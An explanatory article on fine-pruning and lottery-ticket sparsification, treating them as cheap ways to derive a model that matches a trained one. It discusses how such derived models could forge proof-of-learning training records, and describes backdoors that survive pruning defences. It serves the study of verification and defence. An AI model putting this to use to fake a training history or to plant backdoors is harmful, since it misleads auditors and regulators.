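# Fine-pruning and lottery-ticket sparsification as cheap ways to reproduce a trained model's behaviour

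## Reproducing a model's behaviour without repeating its training

Fine-pruning and lottery-ticket sparsification are two techniques for removing part of a neural network and retraining what remains. Researchers published both in 2018, the first as a defence against hidden malicious behaviour in a network and the second in a study of sparse networks that train well on their own. Someone who already has a trained network can also use them to produce a second network that behaves much like the first but has different weights. This matters to anyone checking a claim about how a developer trained a model, because the second network may have taken far less computation to produce than its performance suggests.

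### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025), the most common choice of function in many networks is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The term "weights" usually covers all the numbers learned in training, including the constants. The largest publicly known language models had around a trillion weights in late 2025.

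Four are enough to show the arithmetic. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output:

$$f(x) = 4\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x)$$

The weights into the hidden units are 2 and −3, and the weights out of them are 4 and 1. For x = 1, only the first unit is active and the output is 8. For x = −1, only the second is active and the output is 3.

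Nobody chooses such numbers by hand. Training starts from a random initialization: the developer's software draws every weight from a distribution centred on zero, often a uniform or a bell-shaped one, whose spread depends on the size of the layer. Stochastic gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one step as

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla_{W_{i-1}}\hat{L}_{i-1}$$

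Here W is the full list of weights, and L̂ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over a small random batch of training examples. The gradient ∇L̂ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 0.2 and η is 0.1, the new value is 0.48. Each step updates all the weights at once, and the next step uses a new batch.

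An epoch is one pass through the training data. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, which makes 390 steps per epoch and 78,000 steps over 200 epochs. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that they can resume after an interruption or go back to the best version. A model's training history consists of the starting weights, the data, their order, the settings and the steps. The training record is the saved evidence of that history, especially checkpoints.

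### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning means removing weights or whole units from a network. Setting individual weights to zero is usually called sparsification, and the share of weights at zero is the sparsity. A mask records which weights to remove, with a 0 for each weight to remove and a 1 for each weight to keep. *NIRVANA* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, writes the pruned network as f(x; W ⊙ M), where ⊙ means multiplying each weight in W by the matching entry of the mask M.

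Magnitude pruning, as defined in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), sets a chosen percentage of the weights to zero, taking those nearest to zero first. At a sparsity of 25%, it removes the toy network's outgoing weight of 1, which reduces f(x) to 4·ReLU(2x). The output for x = 1 is still 8, but the output for x = −1 drops from 3 to 0. The damage therefore depends on the inputs, and a user who supplies only positive numbers would notice no change.

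When pruning reduces a model's accuracy, fine-tuning can often restore some of it. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually for far fewer steps than the original training took. Fine-pruning combines the two by removing units that are little used on ordinary data and then fine-tuning the rest.

A lottery ticket is a sparse part of a network that matches the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the network's own initial or early weights. Retraining a lottery ticket begins near the start of the original training, whereas fine-pruning continues from the end. Below, "original model" means the fully trained network, and "derived model" means a network made from its weights by pruning, fine-tuning or both.

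### Three senses of "the same model"

Whether a derived model counts as a copy depends on what it must share with the original. The strictest requirement is identical weights. Copying the file meets this requirement with almost no computation, and comparing the weights number by number detects the copy just as easily. Retraining does not meet it, even with the same starting weights and batches. When Jia and colleagues repeated their ResNet-20 training this way, the final weights were still about 96% as far from those of the first run as an independently trained model's weights would be. They attribute the gap to small irreproducible noise from the hardware and its software libraries, which accumulates over the training steps.

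A looser requirement is the same output on every possible input. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call two such models functionally equivalent. Their weights can look entirely unrelated. Swap the two hidden units of the toy network, each together with its incoming and outgoing weight:

| | Into unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Out of unit 1 | Out of unit 2 |
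|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 2 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| After the swap | −3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

All four positions now hold a different number. The straight-line distance between the two lists is about 8.2, more than the distance from the first list to all zeros (about 5.5). But the function is the same sum with its two terms swapped, so every output is unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many other weight changes that don't change a network's function, such as doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight.

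A layer of n hidden units has n! such rearrangements. For a network with several hidden layers, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product of these factorials as the minimum number of arrangements that compute the same function. Two layers of ten units allow about 13 trillion arrangements. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two sets of weights compute the same function is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

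The loosest requirement is that the two models get the same test score, but models with the same score can still give different answers on many inputs. Suppose two classifiers each get 90% of 1,000 test images right. They may agree on every image if they fail on the same 100, but they disagree on 200 if their errors have no overlap. Prediction agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, distinguishes these cases.

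Pruning a model and then retraining it changes its weights and, except by chance, the function it computes. The process aims to preserve the model's evaluation score. That may be enough for someone who wants a working product, but matching the original's score is a much weaker form of similarity than the word "copy" suggests.

### Who claims a training history, and to whom

A trained model is a file of numbers with no reliable record of how its owner got it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that developers have no mechanism for proving that they performed the computation a given model requires. The prover is the party that claims a training history, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Who fills each role depends on the dispute.

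Jia and colleagues first discuss disputes over ownership. After a theft or a public release, several parties may claim to own the same model. The prover is then the owner, and the verifier is the legal body that settles the dispute.

In January 2026 the South Korean government was assessing companies for a national AI project that required models trained from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko Seokhyun, the head of another firm, alleged that the start-up Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, made by China's Zhipu AI. Ko cited a 96.8% similarity in certain weights. The next day Upstage presented training logs, checkpoints and experimental data in a session broadcast live, KoreaTechDesk reported. Its chief executive argued that weights of that kind look alike in any such model. Ko apologised a day later. On 15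 January the science ministry eliminated a larger company, Naver Cloud, under the same requirement. Asia Business Daily reported that Naver Cloud's model used a vision component and weights from a Chinese model.

When training is outsourced, the model's owner becomes the verifier instead of the party being verified. The owner pays others to run some of the training steps and wants to know that they ran them correctly, since failing hardware or sabotage can corrupt the result. *PoLO* (2025), a proposal for proving training effort and ownership together, also considers payment. A contractor could overcharge the owner by billing for 78,000 steps and delivering a lightly retrained derivative of somebody else's model.

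Regulators may one day need the same kind of proof. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers both a government overseeing companies within its borders and states checking one another's compliance with a treaty. The rules could concern the total computation used to train a model, the contents of its training data, its training settings or its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that knowing the data would also help with ordinary audits, because an auditor could focus on what the model is likely to have learned. A later survey of technical options for regulation and treaties, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), includes proof-of-learning.

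### The 2021 definition, and two shortcuts in three sentences

Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme called proof-of-learning for such checks. The prover hands over a training record, and the verifier tests whether the starting weights look random, re-runs selected steps and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. The prover could, however, forge this record.

Jia and colleagues define the forgery that concerns them by two conditions. A "dishonest spoof" is a record that passes verification and that costs its maker less computation than the training cost the original trainer:

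$$\mathbb{E}[C_A] < \mathbb{E}[C_T]$$

C_A measures the resources the adversary uses, and C_T measures those the trainer uses. E marks an expected value, since both amounts can vary between attempts. A record that takes few resources to produce but fails the check is only a failed attempt. Repeating the whole training without saving any resources isn't dishonest either. Jia and colleagues call this an honest spoof because the adversary has gained nothing from having the original model's weights.

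The definition of proof-of-learning therefore rules out only forgeries that take less computation than the original training. That may be most of what the verifier wants in an ownership dispute or a contract for computing work, but a regulator can need more. Choi and colleagues observe that a developer who hides forbidden training data might be willing to use more computation than the original training took in order to look compliant, and proof-of-learning is not designed to stop such a developer.

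The assumptions favour the adversary, who has the original model's architecture, final weights, training settings and entire training dataset, and lacks only the random choices behind the original run, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. The adversary can also present a record for an approximation of the original, rather than one that ends in exactly the original's weights, provided that the approximation has comparable test performance. This is the loosest of the three senses of sameness, and it allows the adversary to use a model derived from the original.

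Jia and colleagues discuss the two techniques in three sentences of section VII-B of their paper, after describing an attempt to run training backwards from the final weights to a plausible random start. The starting weights they arrived at failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test of whether a set of numbers comes from a stated distribution. They write that the same test prevents other strategies "such as leveraging fine-pruning or sparsification", which can "significantly minimize the computational load" of a forgery while keeping the architecture and the test performance. For fine-pruning they cite a 2018 paper by Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, and for sparsification the 2018 paper in which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced lottery tickets.

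Jia and colleagues give no measurements to support this in the passage. They don't report how much computation either technique takes, how accurate the resulting models are, or how their starting weights perform in any test. In the next part of the paper, they return to fine-pruning as one way to turn the original into a slightly different model with a genuine record of the last stretch of training. They expect the verifier to reject that record because it begins at the original's final weights, and the adversary has no record of the training that produced those weights. The experiment that follows uses one epoch of fine-tuning without pruning.

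The remark contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a party holding the original model's weights can reach comparable performance with much less computation than the original training took. The second is that a test of the starting weights detects a model produced this way. The two techniques may well differ on the second claim, since fine-pruning starts from finished weights and a lottery ticket starts from initial or early ones.

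## Fine-pruning: removing little-used units, then retraining briefly

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg designed fine-pruning to remove backdoors from neural networks (*Fine-Pruning*, 2018). A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They had in mind a user who pays somebody else to train a network. The user has some clean, correctly labelled examples, but doesn't know whether there is a backdoor or what triggers it.

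Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor because their inputs don't contain the trigger. In one of the three attacks that Liu and colleagues reproduced, a face recogniser worked normally unless a person wore a particular pair of sunglasses, in which case it identified them as someone the attacker had chosen. Some units near the end of this network were almost inactive on ordinary faces but active on faces with the sunglasses. Removing units that are almost inactive on clean data might therefore remove the backdoor.

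### The procedure

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. Such a layer slides small filters over its input, and the output of each filter is a channel. They treated each channel as one unit. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run n clean examples through the network and record the average activation of every unit k in the layer:

$$\bar a_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_k(x_i)$$

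2. Remove the unit with the lowest average, measure the accuracy on clean examples, and continue with the next lowest.
3. Stop when the accuracy has fallen below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, the limit was a drop of 4%.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean examples, with a smaller learning rate than in the original training.

The first units removed usually responded to neither clean inputs nor triggers. The next responded only to the trigger, and the last were needed for clean inputs. In the three networks, the backdoor stopped working once 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been removed. Accuracy on clean inputs was still close to the original at that point, so most of the layer was evidently not needed for them.

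The four-weight network from the previous section shows why fine-tuning alone can fail. It computes f(x) = 4·ReLU(2x) + 1·ReLU(−3x). If all the clean examples are positive numbers, the second unit always outputs zero. Changing its weights slightly would not change the loss, so their gradients are zero and fine-tuning doesn't change what the unit does for negative inputs. Pruning by average activation removes this unit first.

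Pruning alone can fail too. Liu and colleagues built a stronger attack that puts the backdoor into the same units that clean inputs use. On the face recogniser, pruning reduced the backdoor's success only after accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23%. But fine-tuning on clean examples can overwrite the backdoor, because those examples activate the shared units and so change their weights.

### Results as a defence

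The face recogniser had learned from pictures of 1,283 people. The second network recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it report each digit as the next one up. The third classified traffic signs, and a sticky note on the sign made it choose a wrong class. These are the results for the simpler attack:

| Task | Clean accuracy before | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after fine-tuning only | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning | Backdoor success after fine-pruning |
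|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 98.8% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 87.3% | 28.8% |

Against the stronger attack, fine-pruning reduced the success rate to 0% for faces and digits and to 36.6% for traffic signs. The rate for signs is harder to lower because any wrong answer on a sign with the trigger counts as a success for the attacker.

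Liu and colleagues did not claim that fine-pruning is guaranteed to remove a backdoor. They tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and they noted that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution with the backdoor intact.

Later results were less favourable. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested sixteen defences, including fine-pruning, against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. Many gave some protection, but the amount varied considerably with the setting. *BadPatches* (2025) attacked a mixture-of-experts vision model, which sends each part of an image to a few of its many subnetworks. Pruning alone did not remove the backdoor. Pruning followed by retraining reduced one attack's success rate to 3.8% but left another's at 31.4%.

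The usual explanation is that the backdoor doesn't always depend on idle units. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The attacker changes some training examples but leaves their labels correct, and the network learns the trigger with units it also uses for normal inputs. Pruning that lowered accuracy on clean inputs by up to four points had no consistent effect on this backdoor. The experiment did not include the fine-tuning step.

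### What a fine-pruned copy keeps

A copy made by fine-pruning performs well on the data used for pruning and fine-tuning, but the procedure does nothing to preserve the original's answers to other inputs. Fine-pruning was designed as a defence and was supposed to change some of those answers. In the four-weight network, fine-pruning with only positive examples would disable the second unit, as magnitude pruning did. With only negative examples, it would remove the first unit, even though that unit has the largest outgoing weight.

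In real networks, a rare behaviour may disappear with the pruned units, or it may persist because it shares units with common behaviour, as the surviving backdoors show. Accuracy on clean data doesn't distinguish these cases. Fine-pruning can also change a network's answers to clean inputs. The traffic-sign network became 2.4 percentage points more accurate, so some of its answers must have changed. A later section covers measuring how often a derived model agrees with its original.

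### Choosing what to remove

Average activation is only one of many pruning criteria. It judges whole units and takes no account of how strongly the next layer uses their output. Other criteria judge individual weights. Let W_ij be the weight from input j to output i of a layer. Magnitude pruning gives it the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$$

and removes the weights with the lowest scores. This requires no data. It works well on many image classifiers but badly on large language models, for which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. In language models with more than about six billion weights, a few of the values passed between layers are around 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these values can matter more than a large weight that multiplies an ordinary one.

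Their method, Wanda, therefore multiplies the magnitude by the size of the input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

X_j lists the values of input j over a set of calibration examples, and its norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of those values. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text as calibration examples. Wanda compares a weight only with the others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights. It leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

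Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, start from the damage to the layer's output. They look for a mask M and adjusted weights Ŵ that minimise the layerwise reconstruction error

$$\lVert WX - (M\odot\hat W)X\rVert_2^2$$

where X holds the calibration inputs, with one row per input feature and one column per example. Finding the best mask and weights together is NP-hard. For the removal of a single weight w_m from one row of W, however, there is an exact answer. With H = XXᵀ, the best change to the row's weights and the error that remains are

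$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}\qquad \varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

The off-diagonal entries of H measure how much two inputs rise and fall together, so the formula accounts for whether another input can compensate for the lost one. Applying it in full to every row would take too long in a large model. SparseGPT goes through the columns of W in a fixed order and corrects only weights in columns it hasn't reached, so all rows can share the slow part of the calculation.

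Sun and colleagues show that ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H turns SparseGPT's criterion into the square of Wanda's. The two methods also performed about equally well when they removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 5.68 for the original model, 7.22 after SparseGPT, 7.26 after Wanda and 17.29 after magnitude pruning.

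### One small layer, three different choices

Take a layer with three inputs and one output, y = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₃, and three calibration examples:

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

We must remove one of the three weights. The error below is the sum of the squared changes in the output over the three examples, first with the other two weights unchanged and then with them set to the values that minimize the error.

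| Weight removed | Magnitude | Wanda score | Error before correction | Corrected weights | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | w₂ = 4.2, w₃ = 3 | 3.2 |
| w₂ = 2 | 2 | 8.9 | 80 | w₁ = 1.88, w₃ = 3 | 2.56 |
| w₃ = 3 | 3 | 6 | 36 | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 | 36 |

Magnitude pruning removes w₁, the smallest weight. Wanda removes w₃, because x₃ is small. The exact error formula behind SparseGPT selects w₂. The square of each Wanda score equals the error before correction, so Wanda makes the best choice if the other weights stay fixed. SparseGPT's formula minimises the error after the other weights are adjusted, and by that measure removing w₃ is the worst choice. Inputs x₁ and x₂ rise and fall almost together, so either can replace the other. Once w₂ is removed, raising w₁ from 1 to 1.88 gives outputs of 15.04, 11.28 and 6, close to the original 16, 10 and 6.

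In the third example, x₃ is the only active input, so no other input can replace it. Fine-pruning would still remove the unit that produces x₃, because x₃ has the lowest average activation (0.67, against 4.67 and 2). If the calibration data lacked the third example, x₃ would be zero throughout and removing w₃ would appear harmless, but the output for that kind of input would still drop from 6 to 0.

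Removing w₁ causes the largest error at first, but after correction the result is almost as good as the best one. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, found the same pattern in real language models. They removed half the weights of a Qwen model with seven billion weights, then adjusted the rest, one block of layers at a time, to reproduce the original's internal activations. The adjustment lowered perplexity from 5,975 to 10.2 after magnitude pruning and from 16.0 to 9.6 after Wanda. In a model with half a billion weights, the gap between the two criteria remained larger after adjustment (31.4 against 20.5).

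### Unstructured, 2:4 and structured pruning

Pruning methods also differ in the size of the pieces they remove. Unstructured pruning can set any individual weight to zero. The weight matrices keep their shape, with zeros scattered through them, so ordinary hardware gains little speed. In 2:4 pruning, two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. Some NVIDIA chips can use this regular pattern to compute faster, and Sun and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times for the matrix multiplications in LLaMA-65B.

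A regular pattern such as 2:4 leaves less freedom to keep the most important weights. Pruned with Wanda and not retrained, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.26 at 50% unstructured sparsity and 11.53 with the 2:4 pattern, although both remove half the weights.

Structured pruning removes entire components, such as units, channels or layers, and leaves a smaller network rather than the scattered zeros of unstructured sparsity. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) compared several versions of structured pruning on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. One version halved the number of layers, and another kept all 32 but reduced the number of values passed between them from 4,096 to 3,072. After equal retraining, the models with unstructured sparsity were the most accurate on average, and the model with half its layers was the least accurate.

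Liu and colleagues used a structured form of fine-pruning, which removes whole channels. It keeps the original model's architecture only if the removed channels stay in the file as zeros, whereas unstructured and 2:4 pruning do keep it. Jia and colleagues' remark that such techniques keep the architecture therefore applies to fine-pruning only under that condition.

### Why a short retraining recovers most of the loss

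A pruned network can perform little better than chance and still contain most of what the original learned. In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) argue that pruning distorts a network's features without erasing them, so retraining only has to realign them. They tested this on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights and a perplexity of 12.47 before pruning. After magnitude pruning, they retrained very small parts of the model for 1,000 steps.

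| Weights retrained | Share of all weights | Perplexity at 50% sparsity | Perplexity at 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 265 | 7,252 |
| Normalization parameters | 0.013% | 17.2 | 58.1 |
| Biases | 0.034% | 16.6 | 37.2 |
| All | 100% | 15.6 | 26.9 |

Biases are the constants that units add to their sums, and normalization parameters rescale and shift the values inside each layer. Neither can rebuild a lost feature. At 50% sparsity, adjusting them repaired nearly as much damage as full retraining did, which supports the idea that the features were still there. At 70%, the gap between the two methods widened, so pruning had damaged more than scale and offset. Retraining only the first or the last layer helped little at any sparsity.

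Small errors also build up from layer to layer, and retraining can counter this. Wagner and colleagues compared two ways of repairing LLaMA-3-8B after 2:4 pruning. When they corrected each weight matrix separately, as in the small layer above, each matrix reproduced its own output well, but the model's perplexity was 19.2. When they corrected groups of matrices together with the non-linear functions between them, perplexity was 10.7. Within a group, one matrix can compensate for an error in another. Ordinary fine-tuning can do the same across the whole network, since it adjusts all of it at once.

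The recovery is often incomplete. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B after removing half its weights. Its perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, compared with 5.68 for the original model, and its average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 54.2% to 58.2%, compared with 60.0% for the original. *LaCo* (2024) reports that loss fell sharply within about 250 steps of retraining after whole layers were removed, and attributes the speed to the weights inherited from the original model. One of its two retrained models improved on various benchmarks, while the other improved on some and got worse on others.

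During retraining, the pruning mask usually stays fixed, so the removed weights remain at zero. Gradient descent can change every other weight, including those in unpruned layers, except the weights of units that stay inactive on all the retraining data. The person doing the retraining can also freeze most of the surviving weights. When Zimmer and colleagues retrained only the biases at 50% sparsity, more than 99.9% of the surviving weights kept their original values.

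## Lottery tickets: retraining a sparse part of the network from its early weights

Fine-pruning keeps the trained values of the weights that survive pruning. Research on lottery tickets began with the question of whether a pruned network needs those values. By 2018, pruning could remove more than 90% of a network's weights without harming its accuracy, but a pruned network retrained from new random weights usually learned more slowly than the full network and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that some pruned networks do train well if each remaining weight starts at the random value it had before the full network was trained.

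### The hypothesis and the search procedure

The hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains a lottery ticket that can start from the initial weights and needs no more training steps than the full network. Let W₀ be the initial weights, and suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at step j, with test accuracy a. A sparse network that starts from m ⊙ W₀, where m is a mask, reaches its lowest loss at step j′ with accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask for which

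$$j' \le j,\qquad a' \ge a,\qquad \lVert m\rVert_0 \ll |W_0|$$

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |W₀| is the number of weights in the full network. Frankle and Carbin called such a sparse network a "winning ticket" because its weights had happened to get good starting values.

The hypothesis states only that a mask exists. To find one, they used iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random initial weights W₀, save a copy, and set every entry of the mask to 1.
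2. Train the network m ⊙ W₀ to the end.
3. Among the weights that remain, find the 20% closest to zero and set their mask entries to 0.
4. Reset all other weights to their values in W₀.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough, then train it one last time.

Suppose the four-weight network from the first section started at (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, 0.6) and training took it to (2, −3, 4, 1). A round that prunes 25% removes the last weight, because 1 is the smallest final magnitude, and resets the others to 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3. The removed weight had the largest initial magnitude, so the mask could not have been chosen from the initial magnitudes and depends on the outcome of a complete training run.

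After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, which is 10.7% after ten rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Each round includes a full training run. One-shot pruning, which removes all the unwanted weights after a single run, also found winning tickets, but iterative pruning found smaller ones that learned faster.

### Results on small networks

Frankle and Carbin tested image classifiers on two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes).

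| Network | Weights | Dataset | Largest gain over the full network's accuracy | Smallest share of weights that still matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | MNIST | 0.3 points, with 13.5% kept | 3.6% |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | CIFAR-10 | 3.4 points, with 4.6% kept | about 2% |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | CIFAR-10 | 3.5 points, with 11.1% kept | about 2% |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | CIFAR-10 | 3.3 points, with 26.4% kept | about 2% |

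The sparse networks also learned faster. With 21% of its weights, Lenet reached its lowest held-out loss 38% earlier than the full network did.

To test whether the mask alone explained this, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask and drew new random weights. Lenet then fell below the full network's accuracy when 21.1% of its weights remained, compared with 2.9% when it kept the original starting values. The weights in winning tickets also moved further during training than the other weights did, which suggests that the original values did not help simply by being close to the final ones.

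In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) replaced the starting value of every remaining weight in a layer with the same constant, keeping only its original sign. The sparse networks trained about as well as they did from the exact values, but did worse when the signs were random. At least in these small networks, the signs of the initial weights seem to matter much more than their sizes.

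### Larger networks and rewinding

The procedure worked less reliably on deeper networks. With VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, and the usual learning rate of 0.1, the original starting values gave no better results than new random ones. To find winning tickets at this rate, Frankle and Carbin had to raise it gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps. With this warm-up, VGG-19 matched the full network's accuracy with as little as 1.5% of its weights. For the much smaller ResNet-20 (which their paper calls "Resnet-18"), they found no winning tickets at 0.1 even with warm-up, but did at 0.03.

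*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a follow-up from 2019, changed step 4 of the procedure to return the remaining weights to a checkpoint from early in training instead of to their initial values. The paper reports that on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, rewinding ResNet-50 to a point 4.4% of the way into training gave a network with 70% fewer weights and no loss of accuracy. The same reduction worked for Inception-v3 at 3.5%, and a reduction of 50% worked for Squeezenet at 6.6%. When Squeezenet's weights went back too far, the sparse network could not learn at all.

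Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for the reason. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights but with the training examples in different random orders. Then they measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two results:

$$W_\alpha = \alpha W^1 + (1-\alpha)W^2,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

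If the error stays almost flat along the line, both runs have ended in the same low-error region, and the starting point is stable. If the error rises in between, the runs have ended in different regions because they saw the examples in different orders.

Averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a bad one. The four-weight network and the same network with its units swapped both output 8 for x = 1 and 3 for x = −1. Averaging their weights, (2, −3, 4, 1) and (−3, 2, 1, 4), gives (−0.5, −0.5, 2.5, 2.5), a network that outputs 0 for x = 1 and 2.5 for x = −1.

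All the full networks except Lenet were unstable at step 0. Halfway along the line, their error was as high as that of random guessing. The pruned networks were unstable too, and resetting them to step 0 gave poor accuracy:

| Network | Full network | Pruned and reset to step 0 | Same mask, new random weights | Point from which the pruned network was stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | step 500 of 63,000 (0.8%) |
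| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | step 1,000 of 63,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | epoch 5 of 90 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | epoch 6 of 171 (3.5%) |

When Frankle and colleagues rewound the weights to these points or later ones, the pruned networks matched the full ones. Lowering the learning rate or adding warm-up, which had made winning tickets possible in 2018, also made the pruned networks stable from step 0. This supports the link between stability and accuracy but doesn't prove that one causes the other.

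A claim to have found a lottery ticket means little at low sparsity, because ResNet-20 could lose up to 20% of its weights at random and still match its full accuracy. With between 80% and 13.4% of the weights left, only masks from iterative magnitude pruning reached that accuracy, and below 13.4% nothing did.

Rewinding made the idea work for larger networks but weakened the original claim. A rewound network starts from weights that have already been trained for hundreds or thousands of steps as part of the full network, rather than from random weights. So Frankle and colleagues stopped calling such networks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead.

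### Restarting only the learning rate

If early weights are a better starting point than finished ones, rewinding should also repair a pruned network better than ordinary fine-tuning does. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) tested this in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*. Weight rewinding returns both the weights and the learning rate to where they were t epochs before the end of training. They also added a third method, learning-rate rewinding, which returns only the learning rate.

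Their ResNet-56 trained for 182 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 up to epoch 91, then 0.01 up to epoch 136, then 0.001. For a retraining time of 91 epochs, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | final | 0.001 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | from epoch 91 | 0.01 for 45 epochs, then 0.001 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | final | 0.01 for 45 epochs, then 0.001 |

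Weight rewinding was more accurate than fine-tuning on every network tested, including image classifiers and a translation model. Learning-rate rewinding was at least as good as weight rewinding in every case, so much of the benefit of rewinding seems to come from the higher learning rate rather than the early weights. When only a modest share of the weights was pruned, the choice of method made little difference.

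With learning-rate rewinding, ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy on ImageNet after losing 83% of its weights. This took eight rounds of pruning, each followed by retraining for as long as the original training. Unlike weight rewinding, the method needs no early checkpoint, so someone with only the final weights can use it.

### The dispute over inherited weights

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Zhuang Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) doubted that a pruned network gains anything from the weights it inherits. (The fine-pruning paper was by a different Liu, Kang Liu.) For six structured pruning methods, they compared fine-tuning the pruned network with training a network of the same shape from new random weights. On ImageNet, a pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.6% accuracy after fine-tuning and 73.0% when trained from scratch, against 73.3% for the full network. With unstructured pruning,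 training from scratch mostly kept up with fine-tuning on the smaller datasets but fell behind on ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues tested lottery tickets and found that, at the best learning rate, the original starting weights had no advantage over new random ones. Frankle and Carbin replied that this depends on the sparsity. Their experiments with VGG-19 confirmed the finding up to 80% sparsity, the highest Liu and colleagues had tried. But with learning-rate warm-up they found winning tickets at up to 98.5% sparsity, and at these higher sparsities, networks with the same masks but new random weights were much less accurate.

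Another reply concerned how Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned, which on ImageNet was for 20 epochs at the lowest learning rate of the original training. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that with 90 epochs and a better learning-rate schedule, fine-tuning a pruned ResNet-34 gave higher accuracy than training it from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found that fine-tuning generally did better, most clearly on ImageNet.

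Pruning and fine-tuning can still be useful for reproducing a trained model with little compute, despite the result of Liu and colleagues. Training the small network from scratch achieved similar accuracy to fine-tuning, but it took at least 90 epochs on ImageNet, several times as many as fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues note that pruning and fine-tuning can save training time when a trained large model is already available.

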